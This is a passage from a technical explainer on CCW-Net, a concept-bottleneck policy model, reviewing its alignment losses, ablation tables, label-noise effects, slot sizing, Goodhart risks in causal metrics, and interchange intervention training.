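2. **Intermission.** The encoder stays fixed while the flow model trains for 50 epochs on its slot values.
3. **Alignment.** The encoder and head train on all the losses until epoch 100 for the aircraft and epoch 50 for CarRacing. The flow supplies eight draws per concept for each input.

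The full objective in the last phase is

L = L_task + L_concept + 0.1 × (L_necessity + L_sufficiency + L_independence + L_presence).

The flow is trained again every 10 epochs during alignment so that its samples reflect the slot values the encoder currently produces. The alignment losses do not update the flow, because training could then lower the necessity loss by making the flow generate harmless values, such as zeros.

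### What the losses add to the architecture

The table compares active shares with and without the four losses. The main aircraft model has 16 numbers per slot, and the main CarRacing model has one.

| Model | Without the losses | With the losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft, main model | 88.1% ± 4.3 | 94.5% ± 2.2 |
| CarRacing, main model | 87.5% ± 4.9 | 89.8% ± 2.5 |
| Aircraft, wider encoder, 16 numbers | 89.2% ± 7.5 | 97.3% ± 1.1 |
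| CarRacing, wider encoder, 16 numbers | 63.5% ± 9.0 | 75.3% ± 3.8 |
| Aircraft, wider encoder, 1 number | 70.8% ± 11.9 | 69.9% ± 11.2 |
| CarRacing, wider encoder, 1 number | 90.0% ± 5.5 | 92.4% ± 2.7 |

The overlap between the intervals in every row does not rule out a real difference. If we treat the ten networks in each group as independent, the published intervals imply a gain of 6.4 ± 4.6 points for the main aircraft model and 2.3 ± 5.2 for the main CarRacing model. The aircraft gain is probably real, but the CarRacing result is consistent with no gain.

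The losses also make the result more predictable. For the wider aircraft model with 16 numbers per slot, the standard deviation between networks falls from about 10 points to 1.5, which matters to a designer who will deploy a single network. The largest benefit appeared in the placebo test.

The losses cannot replace the architecture. When Rountree and colleagues added them to CW-Net on the aircraft task, the active share rose only from 50.0% to 51.7%, while the imitation error nearly doubled, from 0.122 to 0.233. On CarRacing, the active share rose from 33.1% to 37.2% and the imitation error rose from 0.0015 to 0.0276.

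### Which losses matter

To separate the losses, Rountree and colleagues trained the wider model with more than a dozen combinations of them. These are some of the resulting active shares:

| Alignment losses | Aircraft | CarRacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.2% ± 7.5 | 63.5% ± 9.0 |
| Necessity | 91.9% ± 7.8 | 77.2% ± 6.1 |
| Sufficiency | 93.8% ± 4.3 | 72.4% ± 7.0 |
| Independence | 92.3% ± 5.0 | 63.9% ± 8.3 |
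| Presence | 93.0% ± 3.1 | 71.9% ± 8.9 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | 96.4% ± 1.3 | 78.1% ± 4.9 |
| All except presence | 98.0% ± 0.7 | 74.2% ± 4.1 |
| All four | 97.3% ± 1.1 | 75.3% ± 3.8 |

The independence loss alone barely changes the CarRacing result, probably because only one concept is active at a time. If all other slots are at zero, switching on the active slot is the same as switching on all of them, so the loss is zero for any head. The aircraft always has two active concepts, so the loss can be nonzero there.

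The necessity loss alone does about as well as all four losses on CarRacing. On the aircraft, the combinations with the highest shares include both necessity and sufficiency. Most of the differences are small compared with the intervals, so the table doesn't show which combination is best. A designer could sensibly start with necessity and sufficiency, then test whether the other two losses help.

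### Wrong labels do more harm than missing ones

All the alignment losses except the independence loss depend directly on the concept labels. Rountree and colleagues tested two kinds of poor labelling with the wider model. The aircraft accuracy is for lead or lag pursuit.

| Training labels | Aircraft: active share | Aircraft: concept accuracy | CarRacing: active share | CarRacing: concept accuracy |
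| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, no added noise | 97.3% | 96.4% | 75.3% | 93.4% |
| 10% noise | 71.6% | 96.2% | 61.8% | 92.3% |
| 20% noise | 66.1% | 95.7% | 44.9% | 91.7% |
| Only 10% of the data labelled | 93.3% | 95.2% | 77.9% | 90.2% |

A likely explanation is that label noise prevents slots from switching off. If 10% of absent concepts are mislabelled as present, the encoder can't predict which ones, so a slot length of about 0.1 may fit the labels better than 0. The slot still counts as inactive, so concept accuracy hardly changes, but the head receives a usable signal from it.

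The alignment losses reverse only part of the drop in active share. With 10% noise and the main model's narrower encoder, the aircraft's active share was 59.6% (± 12.2) without these losses and 70.4% (± 5.5) with them.

The imitation error did not reveal the noise either, at 0.121 with 10% noise and 0.123 without. In other models, noise is easier to notice. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped concept labels at random in the bird dataset. Flipping 10% of them lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points, and flipping 40% lowered it from 74.3% to 4.0%. The damage was concentrated in about a quarter of the concepts. With 20% noise, accuracy on these was 66%, compared with 99% on the rest, so designers should check each concept's accuracy separately.

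Some training methods make concept models less sensitive to noise. Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, which favours network weights that tolerate small changes. With 20% noise, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss with a preference-based one, and reports that noise reduced task accuracy least in models trained this way. Neither paper measured active shares, so it is unknown whether these methods would prevent the loss in CCW-Net.

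With a fixed labelling budget, these results favour labelling fewer inputs carefully. For the aircraft, however, 10% of the data is still about 50,000 inputs, so a much smaller set might not be enough.

### How large to make the slots

On CarRacing, using 16 numbers per slot instead of one lowers the active share from about 90% to 72–75%, but it also lowers the imitation error from 0.042 to about 0.003. The corresponding root-mean-square errors are roughly 0.20 and 0.05 per command. The aircraft has no such trade-off, since 16 numbers are better on both measures.

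Policies with one number per slot imitate poorly, probably because the action head receives few clearly different inputs. The concept loss pushes a slot's length towards 0 or 1, so an active slot with one number is usually close to −1 or 1. With one of three concepts active, the CarRacing head has about six clearly different inputs and can produce about as many different actions. The aircraft head has about 16, because two slots are active in each of four label combinations. A slot with more numbers can point in many directions, which lets the policy vary its action within one concept.

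The extra room can also hold information that does not belong to the concept. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage between concepts persisted in vector slots even when training put a high weight on the concept labels. They also cite earlier work by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, in which concept embedding models trained on the bird photographs kept essentially the same species accuracy when up to 90% of the concepts were missing from training. The remaining slots evidently carried much more information than their labels described.

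A designer should first decide how much imitation error the task allows, preferably by letting the policy drive or fly. If one number per slot is good enough, as it was for completing the CarRacing task, its higher active share is a reason to use it. If not, splitting a concept such as "left" into "gentle left" and "sharp left" might give the policy more actions without hiding the difference in a vector. This requires more labels, and Rountree and colleagues did not test it.

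If larger slots are necessary, the designer should add the swap within a label to the tests, because the active share can't detect leakage. On CarRacing, slots of eight numbers gave an active share of 67.8% and an error of 0.0037, no better than slots of 16 on either measure, so an intermediate size is not necessarily a compromise. Sizes between two and seven have not been tested.

### Does training on a causal measure spoil it as a test?

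Once training optimizes a measure, a good score may no longer mean what it used to, a problem often described as Goodhart's law. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) for methods that highlight the words behind a text classifier's decision. One common score measures how much deleting the highlighted words lowers the classifier's confidence. They added a detector that recognised these edited texts and lowered the confidence only for them. On film reviews, this raised one method's score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions for ordinary reviews. Even randomly highlighted words reached 0.65.

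CCW-Net could in principle learn a similar trick. The sufficiency, independence and presence losses test one slot at a time, with the others at zero, but the aircraft always has two active concepts in flight. A head could divide the action correctly whenever only one slot is on, yet compute the whole action from a small value in the inactive "dive" slot during normal flight, and all three losses would still be zero. The necessity loss should penalize this, unless the head also learned to recognise the flow's samples.

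Rountree and colleagues therefore keep the estimator of the active share separate from training. It uses real slot values from test inputs, not the flow or the zero reference, and would give the head in the example a high inactive share. This makes the aircraft's rise from 88.1% to 94.5% evidence that the losses changed more than just the quantities they optimize.

This answers only part of the objection. The estimator and the losses rely on the same kind of labels, so a systematic labelling error would bias both. The estimator also leaves the swapped pair out of the aircraft scores, and the losses don't require "climb" to make the aircraft climb. A designer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest active share is also optimizing the estimator's result.

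Testing on held-out data reduces this last risk. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trained language models to perform a task through fewer internal connections. The method accepted each cut only if performance on validation data stayed within a set tolerance, and a separate test set was not used until the end. On that test set, 91 of the 96 final networks met the accuracy tolerance. Senthil Kumar also tested every subset of connections in 19 small networks and found that 11 had no connections that could be removed.

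A second measure is useful because improvement on one measure does not always transfer to another. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one measure of whether their written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, then evaluated them on others. Among four measures that alter the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. *LIFT* (2025) also includes a measure independent of its training intervention. This measure removes reasoning steps instead of editing them, which avoids errors caused by unnatural edits.

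### Interchange intervention training

An older method trains a network to respond correctly to interventions, which requires someone to specify the correct response. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The designer first writes a causal model of the task and assigns each of its intermediate variables to a part of the network. One training step then works as follows:

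1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the causal model on the base, but give one variable V the value it has for the source. The result is the target.
3. Run the network on the base, but copy in the source's values for the part assigned to V.
4. Adjust the network so that its output moves closer to the target.

If the loss is zero for all pairs and variables, the network responds to these interventions exactly as the causal model does.

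In the smallest example, a network computes whether two inputs are both true. It was right on all four possible input combinations but gave the wrong output in 6 of 32 interventions, because each hidden unit also responded slightly to the other unit's input. One training step corrected all six errors.

A larger test used grids of four handwritten digits, where the first digit determines which of the others is the answer. The test grids contained combinations missing from training. An ordinary network got none of them right, while interchange intervention training reached 93.9%. But when Geiger and colleagues copied values only between the same positions in the grid, the network responded correctly to 99.5% of interventions on training data and only 16.9% on test data. A nearly perfect causal score on familiar inputs therefore doesn't show that the learned structure generalizes to new ones.

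For the aircraft, interchange intervention training would need a rule that gives the right pitch and roll for every combination of concepts. Yes-or-no labels are not enough, because the right pitch also depends on how steeply to climb. CCW-Net needs only the labels and a list of mutually exclusive concepts. However, interchange intervention training can require that replacing "dive" with "climb" raises the nose, which none of CCW-Net's alignment losses does directly.

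The result also depends on how the designer assigns variables to parts of the network, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) points out. The original method never intervenes on unassigned parts, so these can still affect the output. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) added a "strictness loss" that copies values from another input into an unassigned part and penalizes the network if its output is no longer correct for the base input. In their tests, unassigned parts had much smaller effects with this loss than without it. The strictness loss resembles CCW-Net's necessity loss but uses values from real inputs instead of draws from a generative model.
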